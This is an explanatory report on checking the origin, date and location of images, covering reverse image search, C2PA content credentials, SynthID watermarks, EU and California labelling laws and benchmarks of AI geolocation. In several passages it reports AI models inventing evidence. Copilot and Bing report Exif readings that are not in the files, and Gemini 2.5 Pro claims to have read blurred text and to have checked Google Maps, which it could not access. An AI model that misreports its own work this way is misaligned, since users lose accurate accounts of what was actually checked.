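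Reverse image search sometimes finds no pages to read. Ullrich and Drchal (2026), in *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC*, describe a system that sends each picture to Google Lens, Google's visual search tool. Lens often returned nothing for older claims, such as those from 2022, or for pictures with explicit graphic content. The missing results for graphic pictures are a serious problem for anyone checking images of wars and attacks.

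Another engine may fill the gap, since each has its own index. In describing its own product, TinEye acknowledges that Google's index is larger but says that its engine gives fewer false matches, finds cropped and edited copies, and keeps results for pages that have since disappeared. First Draft's guide recommended TinEye for sorting by date and Yandex, a Russian engine, for faces and mirrored pictures. Citizen Evidence Lab's *How to* (2020), a guide for human rights investigators, adds Bing and the Chinese engine Baidu and says that the alternatives to Google are often much better. The engines have changed since these guides appeared, but there is still good reason to use several. Cao and colleagues compared the systems in the AVerImaTeC competition and called multiple engines crucial because a single one may find no relevant page.

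Even used together, reverse image search engines cover only part of what people share. Indicator, a publication for digital investigators, notes that the usual engines search the public internet, and it has published a guide for journalists who want to build an engine for their own collections. First Draft warned that Facebook groups, WhatsApp groups and Discord channels are difficult to search. If a picture circulated in a private group for a year, a search may find no earlier copies of it on any engine.

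Stills from videos are harder to find than photographs. *When Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026) ran 16 frames from each test video through Google Lens and collected up to ten results per frame. These results led to the source for 26% of the videos. A system that searched repeatedly in words, using the people, places and events it could identify, found the source for up to 60%, although it examined at most six candidates per video. Search engines tend to index a video's thumbnail or cover image but not its other frames, while titles and descriptions are easy to search. Searching in words can therefore work better than image search for videos, even though it misled chatbots about photographs. First Draft advised verifiers to start with the opening frame, which is often the thumbnail.

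After the search engine finds a page, the program has to extract its text. For the 352 test claims in the competition, Cao and colleagues collected 9,717 addresses through reverse image search and extracted text from 7,814 of them, about 80%. Some of the remaining sites required a login. The extracted text was sometimes just menus, footers or cookie notices. One team, HUMANE, loaded the pages in an automated browser instead and got 15.7% more text about the images.

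Ullrich and Drchal found that Facebook and Instagram in particular blocked their program from opening posts, so the program discarded them. The loss is unlikely to be random, because an eyewitness's original post, or the first post with a false caption, may well be on one of these platforms. A person with an account could open it.

Their program then estimated when each page appeared and removed those that seemed newer than the claim. The competition's rules required this so that systems couldn't copy a later fact-check. But an error in the estimate can remove a real earlier copy or let a later one through. The program kept the first nine remaining pages for each image, a limit that Ullrich and Drchal chose to save space and did not tune. The model that gave the verdict received the text of these pages and a note that a similar image had appeared with it. It did not receive the similar image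 itself, so it could not detect a false match.

If a program reports only "no earlier copy found", a verifier can't tell whether the engine had no match, a login page blocked access, or a date was wrong. The verifier would try another engine in the first case, open the page by hand in the second, and look for an archived version in the third.

### When the matching pages repeat the false caption

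Even when a search finds the right picture, the AI overview that Google Lens often shows above the results can be wrong. A model writes this summary from the pages the search has found. Full Fact tested these overviews with stills from misleading videos it had already checked. *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025) reports that for at least ten clips, the overview either failed to identify the footage as fake or made some other false claim about it. For four clips, all real footage, it repeated the false caption from social media.

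One of the four clips appears to show crowds on a beach in Goa, India, but had circulated as a video of asylum seekers arriving in Dover, on the English coast. The overview described "a group of people gathered on Dover Beach". Another clip showed a plane taking off from Heathrow in May 2024, but the overview identified it as the Air India plane that crashed in Ahmedabad in June 2025. The overviews also described a burning mosque in Indonesia as a fire in Barcelona, and a crowd with Palestinian flags from December 2023 as part of Pope Francis's funeral in April 2025.

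Google reproduced some of the errors and said the overviews were not to blame. Its spokesperson said the visual search had returned websites and social media posts that combined the matching picture with false information, and the overview had drawn on them. Google also said the overviews rarely "hallucinate".

Google's explanation is plausible for the four miscaptioned clips, but it doesn't fit every case. For two frames taken moments apart from the same video game clip, one overview described an air-defence gun and the other a SpaceX rocket launch, which is hard to blame on a false caption. Still, the explanation should worry anyone who wants to use reverse image search as an automated check. If Google is right, the model summarised its sources faithfully, so its answers would have passed a test of whether they agreed with those sources.

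Captions on copies of a picture are not independent evidence, because people who repost one usually keep its caption. If a hundred people repost the Goa video with the first post's "Dover" caption, their posts are no better evidence for Dover than the first post alone, though they do show how far the claim has spread. A program that relies on the most common caption will therefore do worst on the false claims that spread furthest, which most need checking.

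COVE labels a caption accurate if it exactly matches one that reverse image search has found with the picture. This rule makes sense for a picture and caption taken from a newspaper, the kind of case Tonglet and colleagues have in mind. For a viral post, however, it could confirm a false caption just because the search found copies of the same post. The 5Pils system also doesn't assess whether the pages it retrieves are reliable. In a sample of 100 test images, only 1.8% of its answers contained misinformation, but few of its sources were social media posts, which it usually couldn't read.

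Dates can partly solve this problem. The Heathrow video and the footage with the Palestinian flags both predate the events in their false captions, so one reliably dated early copy would be stronger evidence than any number of later posts. A date might not help with the Goa beach example. A page would count as separate evidence if it contained something its author could not have copied from the viral post, such as a longer version of the video, other pictures of the same scene, or the name of the person who filmed it. Different wording alone is weaker evidence that a page is independent, because people paraphrase.

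A source can also turn out not to contain the picture. In November 2025, after an attack on a train near Huntingdon in England, people shared an AI-generated picture of an injured man in a carriage. Google Lens's overview described it as a still from a BBC News report and linked to a BBC article. Full Fact's *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews claim fake imagery shows Huntingdon train* (2025) found that the picture was not in the article, and found no sign of it in any other BBC report. Repeated searches produced other answers, including a still from a television drama and a police training exercise. A program could catch this error fairly easily by opening the linked page and comparing its pictures with the one in question. Asked about the errors, Google said that users could report them with a button. (Google has funded Full Fact, which discloses this in both articles.)

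### Searching news articles when no copy turns up

If no engine finds a copy, there may still be a news report about the event. *NewsRECON* (Tonglet, Gurevych and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that looks for articles about the same place or event as a picture, even if they don't contain the picture, and uses their dates and locations as guesses for the picture's own. Such a system would often be useful, since reverse image search had returned no pages for 172 of the 624 real images in the COVE test set.

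The NewsRECON dataset began with 415,193 articles from 2010 to 2023. A language model discarded those about events that nobody could photograph, such as a change in a government's deficit target, which left 77,538 from the *New York Times* and 11,321 from the *Guardian*. The *Guardian* articles were used only for training. For each article, the language model wrote up to five captions for pictures that could illustrate it. Given a picture, NewsRECON embeds it and the captions, and retrieves the articles whose captions are most similar to it. A second model reorders these articles by how well their locations fit the picture. To estimate the date, the system groups articles that are close in place and time, and a third model ranks the groups.

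The invented captions worked better than the articles' own photographs. After training, a search by caption found a relevant article in the first 100 results 43.7% of the time, compared with 29.5% for a search by photograph. Tonglet and colleagues suspect that photographs contain more misleading clues. For example, two pictures showing the same flag may come from the same country but different events.

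NewsRECON's main test used photographs from the *New York Times*, after the researchers removed the articles containing them. On its own, the system gave the exact location for 30.0% of the pictures and the exact date for 3.2%. Dates are harder partly because a place stays in the news for years, while an event may last a day.

The articles were more useful when a multimodal model read them. Tonglet and colleagues gave the top three to each of five small open-weight models and scored the models' answers from 0 to 100, with partial credit for near misses. Scores rose by 9.7 points on average. The best model, Qwen2.5-VL, improved from 54.9 to 59.4. Larger models with more knowledge of past events might gain less, and the researchers expect newer models to do increasingly well on these test sets.

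Qwen2.5-VL with NewsRECON beat COVE by more than 8 points on the 172 images without search results. COVE did better across the full set of 624 images because it could use the pages that reverse image search found. It seems sensible to look for copies first and turn to news articles when there are none.

The articles can also make a good answer worse. In a sample of 50 photographs, they led Qwen2.5-VL to correct five wrong locations but abandon six right ones. The full test shows an overall gain, so the sample may be unrepresentative, but the model clearly had trouble recognising irrelevant articles. NewsRECON was also limited because it could search only the *New York Times* at test time, and many of the 624 images come from India and East Africa.

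Unlike an earlier copy of the picture, an article about a similar event can't show that a caption is false. If NewsRECON returns a report on a 2018 flood for a picture that supposedly shows a flood in 2023, the caption may still be true, because floods look alike and the same town can flood twice. The report does give a verifier a place and a date to check, and perhaps the name of a photographer who was there.

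## File records, signed credentials and the person behind the picture

A search may find copies of a picture without revealing who took it. To identify the photographer, verifiers check the data the camera saved with the picture, look for signed records and hidden marks, and talk to whoever posted it. Software can read the data, records and marks quickly, but they are often missing, and a verifier then has to decide what their absence means.

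### What a camera writes into the file

A camera saves Exif data with each photograph. This usually includes the camera's make and model, the exposure settings, the picture's dimensions and the time on its clock. A phone with location services switched on can add coordinates. Free viewers display all of this data.

*Finding and Recording Metadata*, a guide from the human rights organisation WITNESS, distinguishes three layers of metadata. The camera records the first. When someone uploads the file, the platform adds the second, which includes the upload time and account details. The verifier adds the third while establishing the source, date and place. Pictures copied from social media have usually lost the camera's layer.

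Even an original file can have the wrong time. GIJN warns that the timestamp may be the manufacturer's default. Suppose a photograph of a march in May 2026 is stamped 00:14 on 1 January 2020 because nobody had set the camera's clock. A program that trusted the stamp would reject a true caption. A second photograph from the same camera can help correct the time. If it is stamped 00:20 and shows a station clock at 15:26, the first was taken at about 15:20. The basic Exif time field also omits the time zone, which causes smaller errors, so a program should not reject a caption because of a difference of a few hours.

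Deliberate changes are harder to catch because free software can rewrite any Exif field in seconds. WITNESS calls Exif data a useful starting point but says investigators should not trust it implicitly.

Exif data are more useful for testing a person's story, and GIJN advises verifiers to draw on them when questioning a source. A verifier who knows the phone model and when the picture was taken can ask the source which phone they used and when they arrived, which someone who copied the picture from a repost would have to guess.

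Checking Exif data automatically takes almost no effort, but few of the pictures that people share online still contain it. Missing data is no evidence against a caption, because pictures with true and false captions lose their data in the same way. The check works better on a model's statements about its own work. If a model reports an Exif reading, a program can open the same file and check whether it contains Exif data. This would have exposed the reading that Copilot invented from a screenshot.

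### How a camera signs a photograph

Exif data are easy to alter because nothing binds them to the pixels. Content credentials add this binding with a signed record. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which develops the open standard for these credentials, calls the signed record a manifest and each statement in it an assertion.

Suppose a tourist photographs the Marina Bay Sands with a camera that supports the standard. The camera writes assertions about the device, the time and perhaps the place. It also computes a hash of the image and stores it in another assertion. It then hashes every assertion, lists those hashes in a short document called the claim, and signs the claim with a private key:

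- claim = [h(A₁), h(A₂), …, h(Aₙ)], where one of the assertions A contains h(image)
- signature = Sign(private key, claim)

Finally, the camera embeds the manifest in the JPEG file. According to C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, a photograph's manifest remains valid indefinitely.

To check the file, a validator recomputes the hashes and compares them with the stored ones. It then tests the signature with the matching public key and looks for the signer on a list of trusted signers. If a forger changes one pixel, h(image) no longer matches the stored hash. The forger could replace that hash, but this would change the hash of its assertion and therefore the claim, so the signature would fail. The forger could also create a new private key and sign the claim again, but the validator would not find the key's owner on the trust list, so it is far easier to delete the manifest.

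If the tourist crops the picture in software that supports the standard, the software adds a second manifest that lists the crop, contains a hash of the new image and has the software's own signature. It keeps the first manifest as the record of an "ingredient". A later validator can't fully recheck the first manifest because the file no longer contains the original pixels. The editing software has to check that manifest on import and record the result, so anyone who relies on the record of the original capture also relies on the editing software.

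Software that doesn't support the standard may crop the picture without updating the record, so the hash no longer matches. A failed check can mean tampering or an ordinary crop, and a program that treated every failed check as proof of a fake would reject genuine photographs. If the tourist then opens the cropped picture in software that supports the standard and saves it, under C2PA the new signer implicitly vouches for the crop, even though the record doesn't mention it.

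### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature from a trusted signer proves that the holder of a particular key signed this image and these assertions, and that nobody has changed either since. It doesn't prove that the assertions are true. A camera set to the wrong date will sign that date, and one pointed at a monitor will sign a genuine photograph of whatever is on the screen, including an AI-generated scene.

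The signature doesn't name the photographer either. It comes from the hardware or software vendor, as the Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* (2024) explains. The group's specification adds an optional assertion that lets a person prove control of a digital identity and state their role in making the picture. C2PA leaves identity out of its core standard to protect privacy, so a missing name is no reason for suspicion. In one of C2PA's examples, a human rights defender films police violence and an organisation removes the defender's details before releasing the footage.

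A correctly signed photograph can also have a false caption. If the tourist's picture circulates with the words "Tower One Hotel, Nakuru", every hash still matches, because the caption is in the post, not in the file. C2PA states that provenance information alone can't show whether content is "true, accurate or factual".

Writing the false caption across the picture is different because it changes the pixels, so either the old signature fails or the new manifest lists an edit. This was the more common practice in Dufour and colleagues' survey.

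The assertions can also contradict a caption. If the camera signed coordinates in Singapore but the caption gives the location as Nakuru, a program can report the conflict. It can also report a conflict if the signed time is earlier than the supposed event, provided the camera's clock was right. These fields are more useful for checking context claims than the signature's validity alone, so a program should extract them instead of reporting only "credentials valid".

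The main problem is coverage, because the standard is voluntary, not every camera supports it, and people can remove the manifest. If a manifest has been removed, C2PA's "durable" credentials let software find a stored copy through an invisible watermark or a fingerprint of the image. A fingerprint search can return the wrong picture, for the same reasons that caused false matches in MONET, so a program should compare the images before accepting a recovered manifest.

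Checking a signature takes little computing, and a valid one from a known news agency is strong evidence of where a file came from. Readers can infer very little from a missing signature. C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without credentials, but advises against assuming anything from their absence alone.

### Watermarks in AI-generated images

Credentials are stored alongside an image's pixels, but a watermark is part of the pixels, so it can survive a screenshot. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's watermark. After a generator finishes an image, a neural network called an encoder adds a pattern of small changes that people are not supposed to notice. A second network, the decoder, later looks for the pattern without the original image or the user's prompt. The pattern can also contain a short code that helps establish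 where the image came from. Because the encoder works on finished images, Google can use it with any generator.

Adoption has grown quickly. Gowal and colleagues counted more than ten billion marked images and video frames in October 2025. By May 2026 Google was reporting more than 100 billion (Tarre, 2026, *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome*), though this figure counts images and videos rather than images and video frames. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao as partners whose output its public detector covers, with Apple to follow.

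Gowal and colleagues compared watermarking methods by setting each detector to flag 0.1% of unmarked images by mistake and measuring how many marked images it missed after various edits. SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partners, missed the fewest, and human raters found it harmed picture quality the least.

A detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about 1,000 of a million unmarked photographs. If the batch also contained 10,000 marked images and the detector found 90% of them, it would flag 9,000 correctly, and nine in ten of its flags would be right. With only 1,000 marked images, it would find 900, and more than half of its flags would be wrong. Google may run its public service at a stricter setting. Gowal and colleagues discuss when a detector should abstain, which is a sensible option for scores near the cutoff.

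People may try to remove a mark from a fake or forge one on a real photograph. A forged mark could help someone dismiss a genuine picture as AI-generated. Gowal and colleagues say that perfect security is impossible and that they tried to make the main attacks difficult and expensive.

EBU Spotlight (2026), a site run by the European Broadcasting Union, reviewed the detectors that the large companies offered by the end of the summer. Its findings show how little of the field any one tool covers:

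| Company | What the detector looks for | What it covers | Reported weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID; Gemini also checks content credentials | Google's images, audio and video at the time, with partners added since | Missed a generated image in a photograph of a screen |
| OpenAI | SynthID and content credentials | OpenAI's images and audio, but not video | Can't find images from before OpenAI adopted watermarks |
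| Meta | Meta's own mark, Content Seal | Images, audio and video from Meta's tools | Missed some of Meta's images after cropping, in a Reuters test |
| TikTok | Content credentials and invisible watermarks | Images and video from ByteDance's tools, including CapCut | Signals can be weak or missing, as TikTok acknowledges |
| Nvidia | Statistical traces of generation | Video from many generators | Gave mixed results in a demonstration version |

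Cropping is one of the most common edits people make before reposting a picture, so Meta's failure matters more than the photograph of a screen. Meta told Reuters that its tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal.

A positive result is good evidence that an image, or part of it, passed through a particular company's tools. It contradicts a model's statement that a picture is an unedited photograph. It doesn't show that the scene is invented, as the blurred photograph of the congressman and his father illustrates, or where or when an event took place. An image with a negative result could still come from another generator, an older version of the same one, or a camera.

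Programs should query a detector directly instead of asking a chatbot. Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* explains that Gemini checks for a SynthID watermark and also uses "its own reasoning" to answer. A reply that a picture is probably real may therefore combine a search that found no watermark with a guess based on the picture's appearance. The evidence record should list the search result and the guess separately.

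### What labelling laws require

Article 50 of the AI Act now requires companies that sell image generators in the European Union to give the output a machine-readable mark that makes it detectable as AI-generated or altered. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date, with extra time for systems already on the market. That extension ended on 2 December, as Jarovsky noted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

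The Act doesn't prescribe a technique, but a voluntary code of practice does. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the Act, the guidelines and the code, describes the code's requirements. Companies that sign the code must use both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark for images. They must also offer a detector, generally free, that shows which kind of signal it found. They have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together. If they succeed, a program may no longer have to query each company separately.

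About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to the European Commission (2026). The published list includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not xAI, which makes Grok, or the image generator Midjourney. The Act still applies to companies that haven't signed, but under the guidelines they can rely on a single technique if it meets the legal standard.

Professional users, but not private individuals, must also visibly label deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-made or AI-altered content that resembles real people, places or events and could pass as authentic. The web developer who made the picture of Elizaldy Co "for fun" would probably not have needed to label it under the EU's rules, though the company behind the generator would have had to mark it.

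The Act exempts standard editing, but it is unclear which edits count as standard. Orrick lists converting a photograph to black and white as both exempt and not exempt, and notes that the guidelines don't resolve such overlaps. A program therefore can't assume that an AI mark always means a picture's meaning was changed, or that a picture without one is unedited.

California's rules also took effect on 2 August, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that the state enacted a new version on 30 September, which applies to any publicly accessible generator, not only those with more than a million monthly users. The new version drops the duty to offer users a visible label but keeps the hidden one, which must identify the company, the system and version, and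 the time of creation. That time could be as useful to a verifier as the label itself, because it shows when someone made or altered the image.

The later stages of California's law reach beyond AI-generated images. Large platforms take on new duties on 1 January 2027 and makers of cameras and other capture devices on 1 January 2028, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*. As summarised in AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025), platforms will have to detect provenance data and disclose them to users, and devices will have to embed hidden disclosures by default. Many ordinary photographs could eventually carry a record of their capture. For now, neither law requires someone who puts a false caption on a real, unaltered photograph to label it.

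### Finding out who posted a picture

If the file contains no useful record, the account that posted the picture may help. GIJN suggests looking at what the person usually posts, where they seem to live, who they interact with and whether they take videos from other accounts. Verifiers then look for the same name or username on other sites. First Draft also suggests running a reverse image search on the profile photograph and checking who owns the person's website.

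Much of this is searching and comparing, so software can do it where platforms allow access. The judgements are harder to automate:

| Question | What a program can collect | What a person has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Is the account established? | Its creation date, activity and earlier posts | Whether a quiet account belongs to an ordinary witness |
| Is the identity real? | Matching usernames, copies of the profile photograph, website ownership | Whether the person, or someone who knows them, confirms it |
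| Were they there? | Earlier posts from the area, contacts who live nearby | Whether their account of the scene holds up |
| Did they take the picture? | Earlier uploads, and Exif data if the file has them | Whether they can supply the original and explain it |

GIJN reasons that older and more active accounts are probably more reliable. This is a reasonable rough guide but would make a poor automatic rule, because a person who rarely posts may be the only witness to a landslide, and a busy ten-year-old account may only repost other people's pictures. First Draft gives a new or quiet account a low grade for motive, but such an account, like an anonymous sender, only leaves a gap in the evidence, so a program should report the motive as unknown.

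A duplicate profile photograph is better evidence. If the same face appears under another name on an older page, the account may be using a stolen identity, or its owner may have chosen a picture of an actor they like. Finding no duplicate proves little, since an image generator can produce a new face for every account.

On First Draft's chart, identifying the uploader through searches earns only the middle grade for "who". Anything higher takes contact with the uploader.

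### Asking for the original

Verifiers do most of their research before they contact the source, so that they can compare the source's answers with what they already know. They then ask for the original file, which may still have its Exif data. GIJN also recommends asking for pictures taken just before and just after the one in question, which the photographer may well have but someone who copied a single picture from the internet is unlikely to have.

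Software can help compare the frames by checking that the camera model matches, that the times run in order, and that buildings stay in place while people and cars move. Matching frames support the source's story, but they are weaker evidence than they were before image generators could make several views of one scene. Missing frames are only weak evidence against the story, because many people take one picture and leave.

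GIJN suggests taking the photographer's point of view during the questioning, and asking when they arrived, where they were standing and what else they could see. If the source mentions a pharmacy across the road, a verifier can look for it on a map. Local knowledge helps check details that aren't on a map, such as whether people really use that road to reach the market, or whether an accent in a video fits the town.

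An AI agent could send the first message and ask for the file. Orrick's summary of the EU guidelines indicates that such an agent would have to disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting. Some witnesses might not answer it. GIJN tells verifiers to check first that a person in a dangerous place is safe to speak, and to consider whether publishing a name could put someone in danger. A program that messaged every uploader could expose people who had good reasons to stay quiet.

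Contacting uploaders takes far more time and effort than reading a file, and many never reply. The lack of a reply isn't evidence that a caption is wrong. Contact is therefore impractical for checking large numbers of model answers, but it can resolve the few cases that matter most.

### Judging motive

GIJN's list of questions about a source includes "Why are they there?" Posts from the days before an event can show that the source was on holiday in the town, worked nearby or was covering the story as a journalist. First Draft gives such evidence its second-best grade for motive, and a program could collect it from public posts.

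A link to a campaign group gets only the middle grade if nothing else is known. The person may want the picture to have an effect, which is a reason to check the caption more carefully. But the caption could still be true, since activists often attend the events they care about and take real photographs of them.

A hostile motive doesn't make a picture false. WITNESS points out that perpetrators of abuses often share footage of their acts on social media, so a program that rejected material from disreputable accounts would discard some of the most important evidence. It would also miss errors if it accepted material from sympathetic accounts without checking it. Motive can help decide which pictures a person should examine first, but it shouldn't change the verdict on where or when a picture was taken.

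## Checking where a photograph was taken

A verifier checks where a photograph was taken by comparing the fixed features it shows with maps, satellite images and street-level pictures. This can work even when the file has no metadata and the photographer is unknown, provided enough of the surroundings are visible. AI models can do part of this work and often name a plausible place within seconds. Deciding whether a photograph was taken at the place in its caption is a different task, and models are much worse at it when the true place is close to the claimed one.

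### How people find the spot

The EBU uses a protest video from social media as an example. The verifier runs a reverse image search on one frame, then lists the large fixed things in view, such as bridges, public buildings, rivers and mountains. Cyrillic signs, Soviet-era concrete buildings and a mountainous landscape would suggest Central Asia or Eastern Europe. Smaller details, such as a power line, a street lamp or a painted kerb, then help narrow the search to one junction.

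Players of GeoGuessr, a game in which people locate Google Street View images, work in much the same order. Radu Casapu, the 2025 world champion, told Georgia Tech that roads and electricity poles are useful early because they often look the same throughout a country. Vegetation, landscape and architecture help once the country is known. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) collects 800 written explanations from Casapu and two other top players, covering 500 scenes. The players cited infrastructure most often. One noted that yellow and black stripes on the ends of a bridge are typical of Panama, and another identified Norway from barely visible long dashes at the edge of a road (Sweden's are short). Some of their clues, such as the look of the Street View car, don't apply to ordinary photographs.

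Once the verifier has a candidate location, they compare the photograph with satellite and street images of it. The EBU recommends also checking that distances match, such as the distance between a lamppost and a traffic light. It also recommends looking at older pictures of the location, because a building on today's map may not have existed at the time of the event. Local news reports and planning records can help confirm the location.

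One matching feature is seldom enough to identify where a photograph was taken. Suppose a city has 10,000 road junctions, and one in 20 has a view of a church spire, one in 20 of a tram line, and one in 20 of a curved arcade. The spire alone leaves 500 candidates, the spire and the tram line leave 25, and all three leave about one. This calculation assumes that the features occur independently. Overhead wires would rule out almost no junctions that the tram line hadn't already, because trams usually need them. Verifiers therefore look for several unrelated features that match. They also look for anything that should be in the picture but isn't.

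### Naming a place from clues alone

Chatbots were very poor at locating photographs in 2023. That year, Bellingcat's *Can AI Chatbots Be Used for Geolocation?* tested Bing and Google's Bard on photographs from Canadian cities, and told them the city each time. Bing placed Edmonton's city hall, a landmark with a glass pyramid on its roof, at a bridge that was not in the picture. For a street in Ottawa, it reported a camera model and exposure settings even though the file had no Exif data, and it linked to a Flickr album that did not exist.

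By June 2025, the best AI models had caught up with Google Lens, the usual tool for finding where a photograph was taken. Bellingcat tested 20 models and Lens on 25 of its staff's holiday photographs, which came from every continent. According to CJR, three ChatGPT models (o3, o4-mini and o4-mini-high) beat Lens. But The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025) notes that the margin was small and that the other models did worse than Lens.

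Two months later, the ranking had changed. Bellingcat's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* dropped five photographs that Bellingcat had since published and scored each answer from 0 to 10. Google's AI Mode came first, and GPT-5 did considerably worse than o4-mini-high, the earlier winner. One picture showed a hotel behind the dunes at Noordwijk in the Netherlands, with a Ferris wheel nearby. Only AI Mode named Noordwijk. Most of the older models had named the right country but chose Scheveningen, a resort whose Ferris wheel stands on a pier, and GPT-5's Thinking and Pro versions put the beach in France.

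Twenty holiday photographs are too few to rank models that score close together, and all of these models are now more than a year old. The Scheveningen error is still a useful warning. The models picked out a real clue but matched it to a better-known place with the same feature, even though the photograph showed no pier. A verifier who opened a street image of Scheveningen would have seen the difference immediately. Bellingcat's founder, Eliot Higgins, compared the new models to an electric whisk, which speeds up the job but doesn't remove the need to check the result, in a remark quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025).

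A model's stated reasons would make that check easier if they were reliable. Talreja and colleagues asked models to locate the 500 scenes and explain how they did it. A language model then scored each explanation from 0 to 100 for agreement with an expert's, taking into account the expert's clues it left out and the extra clues it included.

| Who explained the location | Right country | Agreement with an expert's explanation |
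|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 90.0–97.3% | 56.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.2% | 43.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.4% | 40.2 |
| GPT-5 | 88.4% | 42.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.8% | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B (small, open-weight) | 64.4% | 22.4 |
| A language model told the location but not shown the picture | – | 18.1 |

The experts agreed with one another only moderately, because several sets of clues can lead to the same country. A score of 43 is therefore better than it looks. This disagreement does not easily explain the small Qwen model's poor score, since a program that was not given the picture did nearly as well by listing what such a place usually contains.

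The larger models also invented evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly placed one scene in Ukraine, but it claimed to read a town's name in blurred lettering on a bus stop. It also said it had confirmed the exact spot on Google Maps, which it had no access to. In another scene, it treated a roadside post as proof that the picture was taken in Germany, when it was taken in Czechia. Talreja and colleagues observed that models tend to choose a place first and then find reasons for it. Models also miss small or distant objects, possibly because the software shrinks the picture before the model processes it. A list of convincing clues is therefore weak evidence that the place is right, and a program should at least confirm that each clue is in the picture.

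### Adding image search and feature matching

A model that works from the picture alone has nothing to compare it with. *GeoSearch* (Le-Duc, Nguyen-Son and Dao, 2026) describes a system that finds similar pictures in a database of street photographs with known coordinates. It also runs the picture through Google Lens and extracts the text of the pages that come back. Gemini 2.0 Flash uses the coordinates of the similar pictures and the text of up to five pages to name a location. The system runs this step with four different prompts, converts the answers to coordinates, and keeps the coordinates whose embedding best matches the picture's.

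Web results can be irrelevant, so GeoSearch then compares the picture with the image from the web. One program picks out distinctive points in each, such as the corners of windows, and another pairs them up. GeoSearch tests whether a single change of perspective would move the points in one picture to within four pixels of their pairs in the other. It accepts the match if there are at least 50 pairs and at least half of them fit. For example, a program might pair 60 points on the cupboards and broken plaster in the damaged kitchens in Azgour and Kharkiv, which one chatbot confused. If only 12 of those pairs fitted the same change of perspective, GeoSearch would reject the match.

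This test works best for copies and near-identical views. A single change of perspective can map one photograph exactly onto another only if the scene is flat or the camera rotated without changing position, so two genuine photographs of the same square, taken from opposite corners, could fail. A failed match shouldn't count as evidence that the photographs show different places.

If the match fails, GeoSearch keeps its answer only when the embedding of the location fits the picture well enough. Otherwise it returns the answer of an older system that doesn't use the web. Le-Duc and colleagues tested GeoSearch on Im2GPS3k and YFCC4k, two standard collections of Flickr photographs. On Im2GPS3k, it came within 1 km of the true position for 23.6% of the pictures and within 25 km for 55.1%. The figures for GeoRanker, the older system it fell back on, were 10.1% and 36.5%. On YFCC4k, the best version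 of GeoSearch came within 1 km for 17.5% of the pictures and within 25 km for 35.2%.

Earlier systems had searched a database that came from Flickr, as did the test photographs. To make the test fairer, the researchers replaced it with one from Mapillary, a public collection of street-level photographs, and GeoRanker's score within 1 km fell from 18.8% to 10.1%. But Google Lens searches the live web, where it may find a test photograph's own Flickr page, and the paper describes no step to remove such pages. Finding that page would be a good way for a verifier to identify the place, but the scores may overstate accuracy on photographs that nobody has published before.

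Feature matching contributed almost nothing to these scores. Removing it lowered accuracy within 1 km from 23.56% to 23.52%, whereas removing the embedding check lowered it to 19.85%. Feature matching may still be worth keeping in a verification tool because it produces two pictures with their shared points marked, which a person can look at in seconds, while an embedding score gives them nothing to inspect. Neither method helps with portraits, plates of food or ordinary hillsides, which accounted for many of GeoSearch's worst errors.

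In *GEO-Detective*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) built an agent that decides how much effort a picture needs. Each picture starts with a score of 50, gains 30 for a landmark and up to 20 for readable text, and loses 10 if the scene is indoors. There are smaller adjustments for features such as architecture and image quality. If the score is high, the agent may just ask the model where the picture was taken. For harder pictures, it can retrieve a prompt that worked on a similar image, crop out the useful parts, or run a reverse image search. It then checks whether its answer is complete and supported, and tries another tool if not.

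The test used 1,000 Flickr photographs and compared OpenAI's o3 with the agent running on o3. In the table, "wrong" is what remains after subtracting correct countries and "unknown" answers.

| Difficulty | o3 alone: right | Unknown | Wrong | Agent: right | Unknown | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 74.0% | 21.9% | 4.1% | 77.3% | 18.6% | 4.1% |
| Moderate | 60.1% | 29.2% | 10.7% | 57.7% | 26.3% | 16.0% |
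| Difficult | 35.5% | 45.8% | 18.7% | 40.1% | 22.6% | 37.3% |
| Very difficult | 25.8% | 55.7% | 18.5% | 28.9% | 28.9% | 42.2% |

Zhang and colleagues present the fall in "unknown" answers as a strength, which is reasonable for a paper about how much an attacker could learn, but it looks much worse for verification. On difficult pictures, the agent gave "unknown" answers 23 percentage points less often, but correct answers rose by fewer than five points and wrong ones by almost 19. Reverse image search, used alone, also lowered o3's accuracy on moderately difficult pictures from 60.1% to 50.9%, apparently because similar but unrelated images misled it.

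### Guessing a place and testing a claimed one

In all these trials, the task is to work out where a photograph was taken, but someone checking a caption already has a location and wants to know whether it is correct. A program could guess the location and compare its guess with the caption, but this works well only when the two places are far apart. If a model identifies Singapore with high confidence, a caption that places the photograph in Nakuru is probably false. If the model guesses a district next to the one in the caption, the caption may be false or the guess may be slightly off.

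Turning a guess into coordinates causes further errors. In *GEOCONTEXT*, Zhang and Wang (2026) counted a guess as correct if it fell within 1 km of the true position. One of their Paris sites was 0.76 km from the point their software used for the whole city, so an answer of just "Paris" passed. This inflated the results for that site by 20.7 percentage points. Together with three similar faults, it reversed one of their main findings, which they corrected after reading individual records.

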